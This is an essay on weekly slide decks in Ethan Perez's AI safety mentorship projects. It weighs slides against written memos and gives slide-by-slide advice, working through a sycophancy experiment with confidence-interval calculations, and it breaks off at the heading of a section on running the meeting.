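# Weekly slide-deck updates to research mentors in Ethan Perez's AI safety projects

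## Where the practice comes from and how the weekly meeting works

Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, asks the junior researchers he supervises to bring each week's results to their meeting as a slideshow, with whatever plots, tables and text they want to discuss. He described this practice in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 February 2024. It is a default, and he is willing to drop any of his norms for someone who would work better another way. The evidence that slides help is testimony from people who use them, and none of them reports comparing slides with anything else.

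### Mentors, scholars and research managers

Most of the projects Perez supervises are experiments on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. One project might test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and another might deliberately train a flaw into a model in order to study it. This work moves quickly. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez advises people to keep experiments they run often to under about sixteen hours, so that they can run them overnight, read the results in the morning and build the follow-up during the day. A good week then produces more results than a thirty-minute or even sixty-minute meeting can cover, which he considers a sign of doing well. The researcher therefore has to pick out the results that bear on the next decision.

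Many of these junior researchers come from MATS, a training programme that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. The letters stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, though co-founder Ryan Kidd now gives the name as Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. Participants are called scholars (fellows in MATS's recent pages), and those under one mentor or a small team of mentors form a stream. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports 63 scholars in that winter's cohort. The main phase ran for about ten weeks in Berkeley, and 36 scholars had won places in an extension of several months, more than half of them in a shared office in London. Streams can be large. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models, took ten scholars into the main phase.

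Mentors' time is the programme's scarcest resource. Mentors usually have a research job as well, and when MATS surveyed them, 95% said that hours spent on one more scholar would come out of their own projects. Mentors meet their scholars at least once a week. The median scholar estimated that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, which presumably includes messages and comments on drafts as well as calls. One team of mentors at New York University told applicants to expect an hour's meeting a week for each project, some one-to-one calls, and answers to messages typically within two days. On those terms, a mentor with five projects spends five hours a week in project meetings alone, and has four other projects to think about between meetings on any one of them.

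MATS also employs research managers, who help scholars plan and stay unblocked but leave scientific supervision mainly to the mentor. The role grew out of a trial with Perez. Until then, MATS had offered scholars optional support sessions, run by staff who did not usually meet the mentors. In autumn 2023, as Rocket and colleagues describe it, a MATS coordinator in London began holding a compulsory weekly check-in with each of Perez's scholars. The coordinator asked how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, how much computing the scholar was using and would need, and whether the scholar had feedback for Perez, and summarised the answers in a weekly written report. Perez was enthusiastic and said the notes were adding almost all of the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS then made research management its main form of support. Mentors in the following cohort were less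 enthusiastic, and the median mentor reported a gain of four productive hours over the whole programme.

In *About my Job*, a research manager who worked in London in 2025 describes a job centred on a half-hour weekly call with each scholar. They spend part of the call preparing for the scholar's meeting with the mentor by discussing what the scholar is unsure about and what input to ask for. Managers may also help scholars present results to mentors, and may send mentors a progress summary with anything sensitive removed. This work does not always require deep technical knowledge of the project. A mentor whose scholars have a research manager may therefore have read a short account of how the project and the scholar are doing before seeing the slides, which leaves the meeting free for the research.

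### Three posts in eleven months

The slideshow norm is older than the post that made it public, though Perez does not say by how much. He described it as the way he already ran most of his projects outside Anthropic, and he offered it to new mentors as well as new researchers. His later edits make the dating slightly less clear, because the current text draws on a paper about jailbreaking (getting a model past its safety training) that did not come out until December 2024.

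Perez asks people to "default to presenting results during weekly meetings as a slideshow", mainly because he finds that it streamlines the discussion and is easier for him to follow. He calls a document of results "probably the next best option" and says it is fine for anyone who prefers it. He notes that other supervisors may differ a little. The request takes up a few lines of a long post, most of which is about running experiments fast. The post also includes his rough scoring of a strong collaborator, which gives a weight of 70% to getting ideas to work quickly and 5% to communicating them clearly. The slideshow norm is therefore not central to his method, although clear slides help with some skills he lists under other headings, such as proposing good next steps in the weekly meeting.

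He also says the norms suit junior collaborators, often people on their first research project, and that anyone with two or more machine learning papers as first or joint first author is free to work more independently.

Detailed instructions followed ten months later, on 8 January 2025, when James Chua, John Hughes, Perez and Owain Evans published *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*. It goes through a weekly deck from the opening summary to the slides held back for questions. The instructions came largely from Chua, who worked under Evans, another senior alignment researcher, and Hughes, who worked under Perez. Both were former MATS scholars, and they write that they were not good at research slides when they started. They include some of their own confusing slides next to the good ones.

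Hughes and Perez followed on 20 January with *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*. Hughes, who had been a MATS scholar in the summer of 2023 and was by then an independent researcher working with Perez, wrote most of it. It covers code editors, ways of organising experiments, and two shared code libraries that Perez's scholars use. It mentions slides only briefly, with a pointer to the earlier post. Together, the two January posts show where the material for a deck comes from, which the slide post mostly doesn't explain.

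Henry Sleight is also connected to these projects. By his own account, he led MATS's 30-person research programme in London and later managed the Anthropic Fellows Program, a similar scheme, from the Berkeley research centre Constellation, where he supervised more than fifteen projects at once. He co-wrote the MATS retrospective. He was one of Perez's fellows in Astra, another Constellation programme, when he and Mikita Balesni of the evaluation group Apollo Research interviewed Perez about choosing projects. Hughes and Perez thank him, among others, for feedback on the workflow post, but he is not one of the slide post's four authors.

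### What happens in the meeting

The researchers running the experiments set the agenda. Perez explains in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* that he lets them decide what to present because they know best what needs discussing. He sometimes brings his own questions but doesn't by default, so a meeting may have no agenda if the researcher hasn't prepared one.

Perez estimates that preparing the agenda takes five or ten minutes of thought, or up to an hour when there is a lot to explain or plot and little time to do it in. Making good slides can take a beginner far longer. Perez wants to see concrete results first, so that everyone has something to look at and point to. A supervisor looking at a plot may notice a problem that the researcher missed and that a high-level discussion would have hidden.

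After presenting results, the researcher proposes next steps in order of priority. Perez asks for these even from people who are unsure what to do next. He reasons that the others in the meeting know the project less well than the researcher does, so they can rank a list more easily than they can come up with one. The researcher also gets practice in choosing experiments and feedback on the choices. Ideally, for Perez, the proposals are better than his own would have been and he has little to do except approve them.

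The researcher should also bring specific questions and a rough idea of how many minutes to spend on each item. Early items tend to run long because there seems to be plenty of time at the start of a meeting, leaving later ones rushed or skipped. For people who would rather not keep track of time, Perez suggests putting the most important points first.

Many of these meetings are video calls, so some of his advice is about the software. He recommends learning the different ways to share a screen before needing them, using the setting that keeps faces visible during a presentation so that the presenter can see how others are reacting, and paying for the version that doesn't cut calls off at an hour.

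Perez's post does not explain how the slides relate to written notes. Just after asking for a slideshow, he writes that plots and tables should ideally be in a Google document or in Notion, a shared note-taking and database tool. Elsewhere in the post, he suggests tidying up experiment notes for the weekly meeting and does not mention slides. These suggestions may be left over from an earlier habit of meeting around a document. Or the document may be the full record and the slides a selection from it, which is how Hughes and Perez describe the arrangement in 2025.

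### The written records around the deck

Perez asks researchers to post an update after roughly every full day of work in their project's own channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They report what they did last and how it went, what they plan to do next, and any blockers, which include doubts as well as technical obstacles. He skims these updates and may not reply. He takes between one and seven days to answer some messages and misses a few altogether. He still wants the updates because they can help him notice when someone is spending time on the wrong thing or is more stuck than he had assumed. Without them, the weekly meeting would be almost his only chance to raise these problems.

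Perez asks for full context in any Slack message that reports an experiment, because a mentor with several projects forgets the details of each. Chua and Hughes give much the same reason for opening a deck with a reminder. If a message leaves out one or two facts about how the researcher ran the experiment, Perez may be unable to interpret the result, and he may not see the clarification for another twelve hours or more.

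Close collaborators talk more often than once a week. Many of the projects that Hughes and Perez run have a daily standup, a short meeting in which the people doing the work agree on what comes next. They call it essential for keeping everyone working toward the same goals and delivering on time. Under Perez's own, looser norms, someone working full-time on a project should probably have at least one meeting a week with collaborators besides the one he attends.

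Perez asks each person to book a one-to-one call with him every four weeks, even if they have nothing particular to discuss, because a weekly meeting with the whole team is a poor place to say that a collaboration is going badly. The free-form time is meant to catch problems that nobody thought to put on an agenda. In his experience, people book too few of these calls and hardly ever too many.

The weekly slides draw on a research log. Perez often starts a document when he begins running experiments, and adds plots, statistics and observations as they arrive. He uses the log to remember what he did, to discuss results in weekly meetings and to point other people to. Hughes and Perez describe a team version that they use for many of their projects, a Notion table with one row per experiment. Each row lists the experiment's name, its tags, the people involved, the date of the last update and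 whether it has finished. The row opens onto a page where the team adds figures and thoughts as they work. These pages can be messy as long as close collaborators can follow them, and speed matters more than tidiness. Researchers look back through the pages when they make slides for the mentor, and again months later when they write the paper.

Researchers write notes in the log first and then select from them to make the slides, so much of the log never reaches the deck. An experiment that failed for a dull reason, for example, may get a line in Notion but no slide. A researcher who kept only slides would lose most of the week's evidence.

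Perez still writes documents when he wants a considered opinion on something new. In *How I select alignment research projects*, his interview with Sleight and Balesni, he says that after a day of trying out an idea, he writes up the experiments and the motivation for them, shares the document with people inside and outside Anthropic, and decides from their comments and general reaction whether to continue.

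## Why slides rather than a long document

Perez compares using slides in the weekly meeting with talking through results with nothing on screen and with going through a text-heavy document. Slides are fairly clearly better than talking alone because they let the mentor check the plots. It is harder to show that they are better than a document, which can hold the same plots, tables and proposals. Perez, Chua and Hughes argue that slides save time, make the researcher choose what matters, and help the mentor give better criticism. A well-organised document could do some of this too.

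### Saving time

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez says that slides reduce the time people spend looking for results during the meeting. Opening a notebook, finding the right plot and resizing it can easily take up five minutes of a half-hour meeting for everyone on the call. A document prepared beforehand would save the same time, though.

Slides work better than a document when the mentor wants to skip something. Chua and Hughes imagine a mentor who sees a mention of data augmentation (making extra training examples by altering existing ones), remembers it from last time and asks to move on. The mentor may also have read the results already and want to discuss something else. Skipping is harder with a document in a meeting, because the researcher usually controls the scrolling and the mentor can't easily tell where the familiar part ends. Someone reading a document alone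 can skip as fast as with slides.

Perez also finds it easier to pay attention to slides than to a text-heavy document. Naegle offers a likely explanation in *Ten simple rules for effective presentation slides*. Reading and listening to speech use the same mental channel, so people who see full sentences while someone is talking will read, listen, or do both badly. They can, however, take in a picture and speech together. If so, the worst arrangement is a long document on a shared screen with the researcher talking over it. Cutting most of the text would solve the problem, and so would having everyone read in silence.

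Perez's preference for slides is partly personal, so a mentor who reads quickly and dislikes presentations could reasonably ask for a document. Slides save minutes in the meeting but take the researcher hours to prepare, which makes sense only if the mentor's time is much scarcer than the researcher's or the preparation is useful in itself.

### Choosing what to show

Perez gives clear communication only 5% of the weight in his scoring, but the other weights help explain his interest in slides. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, with 45 points for speed of implementation and 25 for making things work at all. Driving the project's direction counts for 20%, split evenly between day-to-day decisions and larger questions about what to study. The last 5% covers such things as being a good teammate. These weights are for his own kind of highly experimental work on language models, and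 they vary with a person's role. With junior people, he generally puts execution ahead of direction because he has often set the direction himself.

A very fast researcher can discuss an idea with Perez one day and report the next day whether it worked. The fastest researchers therefore have the most results to leave out of a weekly meeting. Choosing which results to present also draws on the 20% for direction, because the researcher has to know which question matters most to the project. A weekly deck probably gives Perez evidence about much more than the 5%.

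Chua and Hughes advise a researcher who has tried ten experimental setups to start with the best one, or the one the mentor would find most interesting, and to leave most of the others out of the main slides. Naegle gives similar advice about thesis committees, comparing their members to cats that will chase any shiny bauble on a slide. An unimportant result can take up ten minutes of discussion because it is on the screen.

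The slide format does less to keep updates short than it first appears. A researcher can make sixty slides or write a one-page document, and the real limit is the length of the meeting. Slides do make an overrun easier to see in advance. By Naegle's rule of at most a minute per slide, forty slides clearly won't fit into half an hour. It's harder to notice the time added by one more plot at the bottom of a long document.

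Showing only the best result can also mislead a mentor. Suppose none of the ten setups has any real effect, and each has an independent one-in-twenty chance of looking like a success. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A mentor who doesn't know about the other nine setups can't allow for this. Chua and Hughes suggest putting the others in backup slides, which helps if the researcher mentions them or the mentor asks.

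Going through the research log makes this less likely. In its listing for summer 2026, MATS describes a stream on AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they turn out to be untrustworthy. Its weekly one-hour meetings are for going through the scholar's log and giving high-level guidance. The work is experimental and fairly close to what Perez's scholars do, so the difference in format probably comes more from the mentor's taste than from the subject. A mentor looking at the log can see the failed runs, and may notice that a failure the scholar thought dull is the most interesting result of the week. But the mentor also has to do some of the sorting that a scholar would do when making a deck. That seems worthwhile early in a project, when the scholar can't yet tell which results matter, but not in a week with thirty experiments.

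### Getting better criticism

Chua and Hughes want prompts and error bars on the slides because the researcher's conclusions may be wrong, and other people need the "raw ingredients" to find out. Suppose a scholar reports that extra training made a model less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes). A mentor who hears only this conclusion can't give much feedback. If the slides show the prompts, the mentor might notice that the scholar told the model to be honest only when testing the trained version, which could explain the whole effect.

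Perez's scoring of clear communication includes whether the researcher finds the supervisors' feedback helpful. This makes poor feedback partly the researcher's responsibility, which is a little harsh but sensible when the mentor sees so little of the work directly.

The ranked list of next steps gets a different kind of criticism. Perez expects mentors to find ranking experiments easier than inventing them. To invent a good experiment, a mentor has to remember what the team has tried, what the code can already do and how long a run takes, but ranking four proposals mostly requires knowing what the project is for. Perez also thinks the main thing to get from a mentor is a strong sense of what the mentor would say, and each list is a guess at this, which the mentor corrects within the hour.

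However, a list can narrow the discussion. If all four proposals assume that the dataset is sound, ranking them won't reveal a problem with the dataset, so the mentor still has to ask what is missing. The method also works just as well in a document, so it is only a weak argument for slides, though a better one for coming prepared.

### Tufte, Amazon and the case for prose

Edward Tufte, PowerPoint's best-known critic, argues in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* that slides help the speaker at the expense of the content and the audience, and that their fans are rarely audience members. Perez is an exception, since he watches far more of these decks than he presents. Bullet points are one of Tufte's main targets. He takes an example from an article on business planning by Gordon Shaw, Robert Brown and Philip Bromiley, in which a company lists more market share, more profit and more new products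 as its goals. The list leaves open whether new products will bring in the profit or the profit will pay for the new products. These are different strategies, and someone explaining the plan in a paragraph would have to choose between them.

His most serious example is the space shuttle Columbia. While it was in orbit in January 2003, Boeing engineers prepared slides on whether debris had damaged its left wing. The key slide had a reassuring headline about test data, but its last lines, several bullet levels down, gave the volume of the debris as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. NASA officials took the slides to mean that the shuttle was safe and did not investigate further. The board that investigated the shuttle's destruction criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers.

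The case is less damaging to short decks than Tufte suggests, because it is also an argument against crowded slides and spoken summaries. The Boeing slides had a median of 97 words each, more than double the 40 he found on text-only slides from the internet. The board also reported that the uncertainties were lost when a manager condensed the presentation into an informal spoken briefing.

Jeff Bezos banned PowerPoint from Amazon's senior team meetings in June 2004. In an email reproduced in Business Insider's *A 2004 email from Jeff Bezos explains why Powerpoint presentations aren't allowed*, he argued that writing a good memo forces its author to work out what is more important than what and how things are related, while slides let people gloss over ideas. He added that bullet points typed into Word would be just as bad. Amazon's meetings began instead with everyone silently reading a six-page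 memo. In a shareholder letter quoted in Banking Exchange's *Handstands and six-page memos from Amazon*, Bezos compared this to a study hall and admitted that the quality of the memos varied widely. He also thought that memos reduced interruptions, because a question that occurs to a reader on page 2 may be answered on page 4, according to his remarks in Anecdote's *Amazon's six page narrative structure* (2018).

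Tufte and Bezos both argue that slides let an author leave out the reasoning that connects one point to the next without anyone, including the author, noticing. According to ExP Platform's *Narrative not PowerPoint*, a speaker can improvise the explanation of a bullet point but has to think harder to put it in complete sentences. This seems right, but Bezos went further and said that nobody can write a six-page narrative memo without thinking clearly. Hustad (2013) questioned that claim in *For 2013, think a bit more, say a lot less*, and Huynh (2026) argues in *On the Death of Amazon’s Writing Culture* that AI has made it false. Huynh, who spent almost twenty years at Amazon, retells an account of a senior product manager there who presented a six-page document while obviously reading it for the first time. AI can produce slides just as easily, so in either format the best protection is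 that the author has to answer questions.

Chua and Hughes recommend a very different deck from the ones Tufte attacks. Most of it is large, simple charts that show the prompts and error bars, with more detail in backup slides. The interruptions Bezos wanted to avoid are much of the reason for meeting a mentor, who can ask about a missing step as soon as it comes up.

This reply works better for individual experiments than for the argument built on them. Error bars and prompts help a mentor check one result. But a scholar can show four sound plots without ever writing down why they together support the conclusion, and if nobody asks, the backup slides go unseen. Tufte's complaint about sequence also still applies. People compare results most easily when they are side by side, and a mentor comparing this week's plot with one from six slides ago has to rely on memory.

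### What experiments on slides have found

In *How the Design of Presentation Slides Affects Audience Comprehension*, Garner and Alley tested two slide designs on 110 engineering undergraduates, who watched an eight-minute talk on how MRI scanners detect tumours. All heard the same recorded narration, but 59 students, chosen at random, saw slides with a full-sentence headline above a relevant image, while the other 51 saw topic headings and bullet points, often with images as well. In essays explaining the process afterwards, the sentence-headline group averaged 9.39 points out of 15, against 6.73 for the bullet-point group, and made fewer errors of understanding (0.98 per essay against 1.54). The sentence-headline group also did better on a surprise test about a week later, scoring 7.77 out of 10 against 5.52.

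The sentence-headline group was no better at remembering facts straight after the talk, but it was better at explaining how the steps connected, which Tufte thinks bullet points obscure. Alley had already written a book recommending the sentence-headline design, but the markers did not know which slides each student had seen. The two decks also differed in several ways, including the number of words, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Both groups saw slides, so it also can't show whether a written explanation would have worked better than either deck.

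In *Does a presentation's medium affect its message?* (2017), Moulton, Türkay and Kosslyn randomly assigned 146 people to make a short business pitch with PowerPoint, with Prezi (which pans and zooms across one large canvas), or with no visual aids. The presenters had 45 minutes to prepare and spoke over Skype to 153 people playing company executives. The audience rated PowerPoint pitches about as effective as purely spoken ones (2.63 and 2.66 out of 5) and Prezi pitches more effective than either. In a second experiment, with 1,069 people online, the format of a recorded pitch made no difference to how well viewers remembered or understood the business case, though the researchers hesitate to conclude much from that.

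Moulton and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies, nearly all about teaching. Students preferred PowerPoint to traditional lectures in 21 of 26 studies, but 17 of 28 studies of performance found no difference. The studies had serious flaws, such as letting lecturers choose their own format, but they suggest that people can like slides without learning more from them. So Perez's comment that he finds slides easier to follow is a good reason to give him slides, but weaker evidence that he understands the results better.

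One experiment in the review comes closer to comparing slides with a document. Guadagno and colleagues gave undergraduates the same statistics about a football recruit as a written summary, printed slides or animated slides on a computer. Those who saw the animated slides tended to rate the recruit more highly. The researchers used a single presentation, so the effect may not generalise. If it does, a mentor could find a weak result more convincing on a slide than on paper, and so be less likely to criticise it.

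A mentor meeting is somewhat like these lectures and pitches. The mentor looks at visuals while someone talks, often over video, and may have forgotten many of the project's details. But the mentor also knows the field, interrupts freely, and has to help decide what to run next week rather than pass a test or accept an offer. None of the experiments measured how good the audience's advice was. Garner and Alley give moderate support for one way of designing slides, but neither they nor Moulton and colleagues show that slides work better than a document.

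### When a document is the better choice

Conceptual arguments usually need prose. If a project depends on what should count as deception by a model, for example, the mentor has to compare definitions and reread steps of the argument, which is hard while someone else is advancing the slides. Perez gives credit for project direction to people who notice that a team has lost its way and help clear up the confusion, such as by writing a document.

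In a bulleted project plan, too, a team can list five experiments without explaining why the second depends on the first, or what result would make them stop. These gaps are easy to fix before the work starts but may set the team back by weeks afterwards. MATS traditionally has its fellows submit a research plan midway through the programme, separately from what they show their mentors each week.

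People who miss the meeting also need something written, because they get the slides without the explanation. The Boeing slides on Columbia later circulated as email attachments. One commenter on Chua and Hughes's post recommends making self-explanatory slides, as management consultants do, but this tends to put back the words that Chua and Hughes want to remove. A page of prose with the main plots is probably easier to write and read. For a large table that people need to study, Tufte recommends a paper handout, and on a video call a link to the full table serves the same purpose.

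A team that normally uses slides can borrow Amazon's method when it has a difficult argument to discuss. The researcher brings two or three pages, and everyone reads them in silence for the first ten minutes before discussing them.

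## How to build the deck, slide by slide

Chua and Hughes start a weekly deck with a summary and an agenda, go through the experiments, and end with proposed next steps. Anything else goes after these slides as backup.

An example project helps to show what belongs on each slide. Suppose a scholar wants to make a model less sycophantic and has 1,000 factual questions, each with a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer. At first the model agrees with the user on 514 of them (51.4%). After the scholar trains it on examples of an assistant politely disagreeing, it agrees on 416 (41.6%). The two percentages come from a sample chart in Chua and Hughes's post, and the rest is invented.

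### The summary and the agenda

Chua and Hughes begin with a reminder of the last meeting's takeaways and then say whether the week's experiments worked. They add what they want to discuss and, if there is room, a simple plot on the right. Supervisors in other fields ask for the same reminder. In *Guidelines for project meetings*, a professor at Stony Brook University admits to forgetting a discussion by the next day and tells students not to assume their supervisor remembers even the project's goal.

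The mentor needs to hear early whether the experiment worked because the answer changes what help to give. If it worked, the mentor will look for mistakes, missing controls and other settings to try it in. If it failed, the mentor will try to work out why, and may suggest better training data or a different prompt. If the scholar can't tell yet, the summary should say so.

In the example, the scholar might write that last week's plan was to train on polite disagreement, that sycophancy fell from 51.4% to 41.6%, and that the main question for discussion is which control to run. One commenter on Chua and Hughes's post also suggests opening with the purpose of the meeting. A researcher who only wants to inform the mentor needs a different discussion from one who wants advice on a specific choice or on the project's overall direction.

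The agenda slide lists the main topics in order of priority, with the number of slides and minutes for each. For a half-hour meeting, the scholar could allow three minutes for the summary and agenda, twelve for the main result (two slides), five for a check that the trained model still agrees with users who are right (one slide), and ten for next steps (one slide). The mentor can then judge whether looking closely at the prompt would take time from something more important. Scholars who share a meeting should agree beforehand on how to divide it.

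The next steps are an exception to the order of priority. They come last because they depend on the results, but they may be the most useful part of the meeting, so the scholar needs to keep ten minutes free for them.

### The setup and the main chart

Chua and Hughes always include the prompt, ideally beside the plot. If it is long, they shorten it and put the full version at the back of the deck. In the example, the slide would show one question, the user's wrong suggestion and the model's reply. The mentor could then see that the scholar counts only agreement with wrong answers. If the scholar counted every disagreement as a success, a model that learned to contradict everyone would score well.

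The commenter recommends showing real prompts and outputs because it is harder to fool yourself when you look at them. For instance, you might see in the replies that the trained model often declines to choose an answer, which would lower the sycophancy score without making the model more truthful.

The chart should be as large as possible, partly because video calls can make small text unreadable. Chua and Hughes label the axes, say whether higher or lower is better, and print the values on the bars so nobody has to read them off the axis. Here the label could be "Agreement with the user's wrong answer (%), lower is better". The *slide and graphic checklist*, a guide for research talks, recommends labelling the parts of a chart directly instead of using a legend, which also saves the viewer from looking back and forth.

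Chua and Hughes allow three to five colours on a bar chart and at most three types of model on a slide, typically the model before the intervention, a control, and the model after it. The commenter thinks more than three bars are fine, and suggests making them horizontal so the labels run the same way. The right number of bars probably depends on what they show. Five bars are easy to follow if they show one model trained on five dataset sizes, but if they show five unrelated methods, the mentor has ten pairs to compare.

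The commenter also prefers titles with verbs to titles such as "Summary" or "Discussion". Naegle similarly recommends stating the slide's message in the heading, and sentence headlines were part of the design that did better in Garner and Alley's experiment. "Sycophancy fell by 9.8 points after training" would be a good title for the scholar's chart, but "Training made the model more honest" would not, because the chart doesn't establish that interpretation.

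Bar charts work less well for trends. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez recommends logarithmic axes for most plots involving model size, amount of data or computing power. A power law (one quantity varying as a fixed power of another) appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which makes it easier to spot and extrapolate. In a paper on jailbreaking, he and his colleagues saw power laws only when they plotted the negative logarithm of the attack success rate on such axes, instead of the rate itself.

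### Repairing a bad slide

Chua and Hughes show two bad slides in their post. The first has so many bar charts that the main point is hard to find, and its labels run diagonally. They would move this slide to the backup slides. The second is a heatmap, a grid of coloured values in which the viewer has to trace each cell back to its row and column. They would replace it with a bar chart of its most important results.

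The scholar in the example might make a similar mistake. The first draft is titled "Results" and has six small charts, one for each subject the questions cover. Each chart compares seven versions of the model under names copied from the code, and its vertical axis is labeled only "score". A mentor would need several minutes to work out what the scholar had learned.

To repair it, the scholar can start with the question the mentor most needs answered, which is whether training reduced sycophancy. One chart with two bars, each averaged over all the subjects, is enough to answer it. The scholar gives the chart a full sentence as its title, replaces the code names with "before training" and "after training", and moves the six charts to the back. If the second bar shows the best of seven versions, the scholar should say so on the slide and, ideally, test that version again on new questions.

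Averaging can hide an important exception, though. If sycophancy fell in five subjects but rose in medicine, the medical result deserves its own slide.

### Error bars on the difference

A mentor will want to know whether a result could be luck. For a proportion, Chua and Hughes use a quick formula for the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Here p is the proportion and N is the number of samples. The 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × SE. If the scholar repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true proportion. With only 100 questions, a score of 51.4% would have a standard error of about 5 points and an interval from 41.6% (the trained model's score) to 61.2%.

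The scholar cares more about the change in sycophancy than about either score, so the error bar should go on the difference, as the commenter advises. If the two models answered separate random samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. The table keeps the percentages fixed and changes the number of questions.

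| Questions per model | Margin on the 9.8-point fall | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.8 points | −4.0 to 23.6 points |
| 300 | ±7.9 points | 1.9 to 17.7 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.4 points | 5.4 to 14.2 points |

With 100 questions, the data are compatible with no change or even a small rise in sycophancy, but with 300 or 1,000 questions, the interval excludes zero.

Separate error bars on the two scores can mislead in either direction. At 300 questions, the interval is 45.7% to 57.1% for the original model and 36.0% to 47.2% for the trained one. These intervals overlap, so a mentor might dismiss the difference even though its own interval excludes zero. If the scholar draws bars of one standard error instead, a mentor might accept a difference whose interval includes zero. At 150 questions, for example, those bars would not overlap, but the margin on the 9.8-point fall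 would be ±11.2 points.

Arawjo (2026) complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies often plot one standard error either side of the score, usually without a clear label. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but viewers assume it almost certainly does. Chua and Hughes avoid this by multiplying the standard error by 1.96. The scholar should still label the bars as 95% intervals, and could print "fall of 9.8 points (1.9 to 17.7)" next to them.

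Perez suggests similar numbers of examples, but to make experiments faster. He recommends cutting a large test set to 1,000 examples or even 300. In some earlier experiments he found that 300 was the minimum for clean trends, and he considers 1,000 fairly safe. In the sycophancy example, 300 questions per model are just enough to exclude zero. If the true fall were 9.8 points, an experiment of that size would detect it only about two times in three, and the scholar would need about 400 questions per model to detect it four times in five. Smaller effects need many more. Even with 1,000 questions per model, the scholar would miss a true fall of 3 points nearly three times in four.

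### When the simple formula is wrong

Most scholars would give both models the same questions. The two scores are then not independent, because a question that leads one model to agree with the user will often lead the other to do the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference between the models' scores on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences.

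Suppose that on 174 of the scholar's 1,000 questions only the original model agreed with the user, on 76 only the trained model did, and on the other 750 the two behaved alike. The differences for these three groups are 1, −1 and 0. Their average is (174 − 76)/1,000, or 9.8 points as before, and their variance is 0.25 − 0.098², or about 0.240. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.240/1,000), or about ±3.0 points instead of ±4.4. The scholar can get this narrower margin without running anything new, but needs to have saved the result for each question.

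A mentor who wants a rough answer during the meeting can use a shortcut. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on tests of correctness and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For the original model in the example, that would give ±3.1 points. Sycophancy may not behave exactly like correctness, so the scholar should do the full calculation before relying on this estimate.

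N is also easy to overstate. Ten answers to each of 100 questions are not 1,000 independent samples, so Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first. The extra answers still help, because in paired comparisons Wang usually found more noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question than from the choice of questions.

Several versions of one question cause the same problem, and a sycophancy test can easily contain them, for example if the scholar rewrites each question with a confident user and a hesitant one. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language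 model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

The formula is unreliable when a score is near 0% or 100%. If the trained model agreed with the user on none of 50 questions, the standard error would be zero, which wrongly implies certainty that it never would. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, which is available in the Python library SciPy, or a simple Bayesian one. For 0 out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%. In the paper's simulations, which spread true scores evenly from 0% to 100%, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The problem matters less for the scholar's scores, which are close to 50%.

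Chua and Hughes warn that their formula for error bars leaves out differences between random seeds and between wordings of the prompt. A second training run with another seed might produce a model that agrees with the user 47% of the time. Testing the first model on 10,000 questions would not reveal this, because it would only measure that model more precisely. The scholar has to repeat the training, and can then show each run as a dot on the chart. If that is too expensive for now, the scholar can add a note saying "one training run" so the mentor knows what the error bar leaves out.

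### Next steps and requests

The last main slide lists the proposed next steps in order of priority, along with any requests for resources, such as more computing power. Chua and Hughes ask the mentor whether the priorities are right.

In the example, the scholar might first propose training a control model on the same number of ordinary answers, to check whether any extra training would have reduced sycophancy. The scholar could then propose running two more seeds, followed by a test in longer conversations. It would help to list roughly how long each would take, because a mentor might move the conversation test up if it takes an hour and the new seeds take three days. The request should be just as specific, such as enough computing time for two more training runs by Thursday.

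### Backup slides and the length of the deck

Chua and Hughes choose backup slides by predicting what the mentor will ask. A slide that defines sycophancy and gives a good example is useful if a new collaborator joins the call. Another can show the full prompt, with a box or arrow marking the part that matters. If training didn't help, the mentor will probably ask whether the scholar tried more data, and a bar chart comparing 1,000 training examples with 20,000 is enough to start with. Backup slides also cover the training data, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and, after a failure, a plot of the training loss.

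They also put proposed baselines, simple comparisons that could invalidate the result, in the backup slides. For example, the scholar could test the original model with one added sentence telling it to ignore the user's opinion. If this brought sycophancy down to 35%, there would be little reason to train the model. Such a baseline seems too important to leave at the back, so once the scholar has run it, it should go on the main chart.

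Backup slides can be wordy, and Chua and Hughes are happy to include plots they haven't had time to tidy. The *slide and graphic checklist* allows only five backup slides, formatted as carefully as the main ones. That may suit a conference talk, but in a weekly meeting most of these slides will never appear on screen. The commenter says even crummy slides are fine, and advises against spending an hour to save the audience five minutes.

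The scholar's deck has six main slides and could easily have fifteen more behind them. It is still short, because each main slide has one idea and the mentor can discuss all six in half an hour. Naegle's limit of a minute per slide is for talks, and a mentor who keeps asking questions will need longer. Putting the same material on three crowded slides would not save time. Naegle splits a complicated diagram across several slides, adding one part at a time, which makes the deck longer but easier to follow. Results that the mentor needs to compare should stay together, though, so the bars for before and after training belong on the same slide.

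## Using the deck in the meeting, and what it costs

The scholar in the sycophancy example has six main slides and half an hour to get a decision from the mentor. How the scholar runs the meeting matters about as much as what is on the slides.

### Running the meeting

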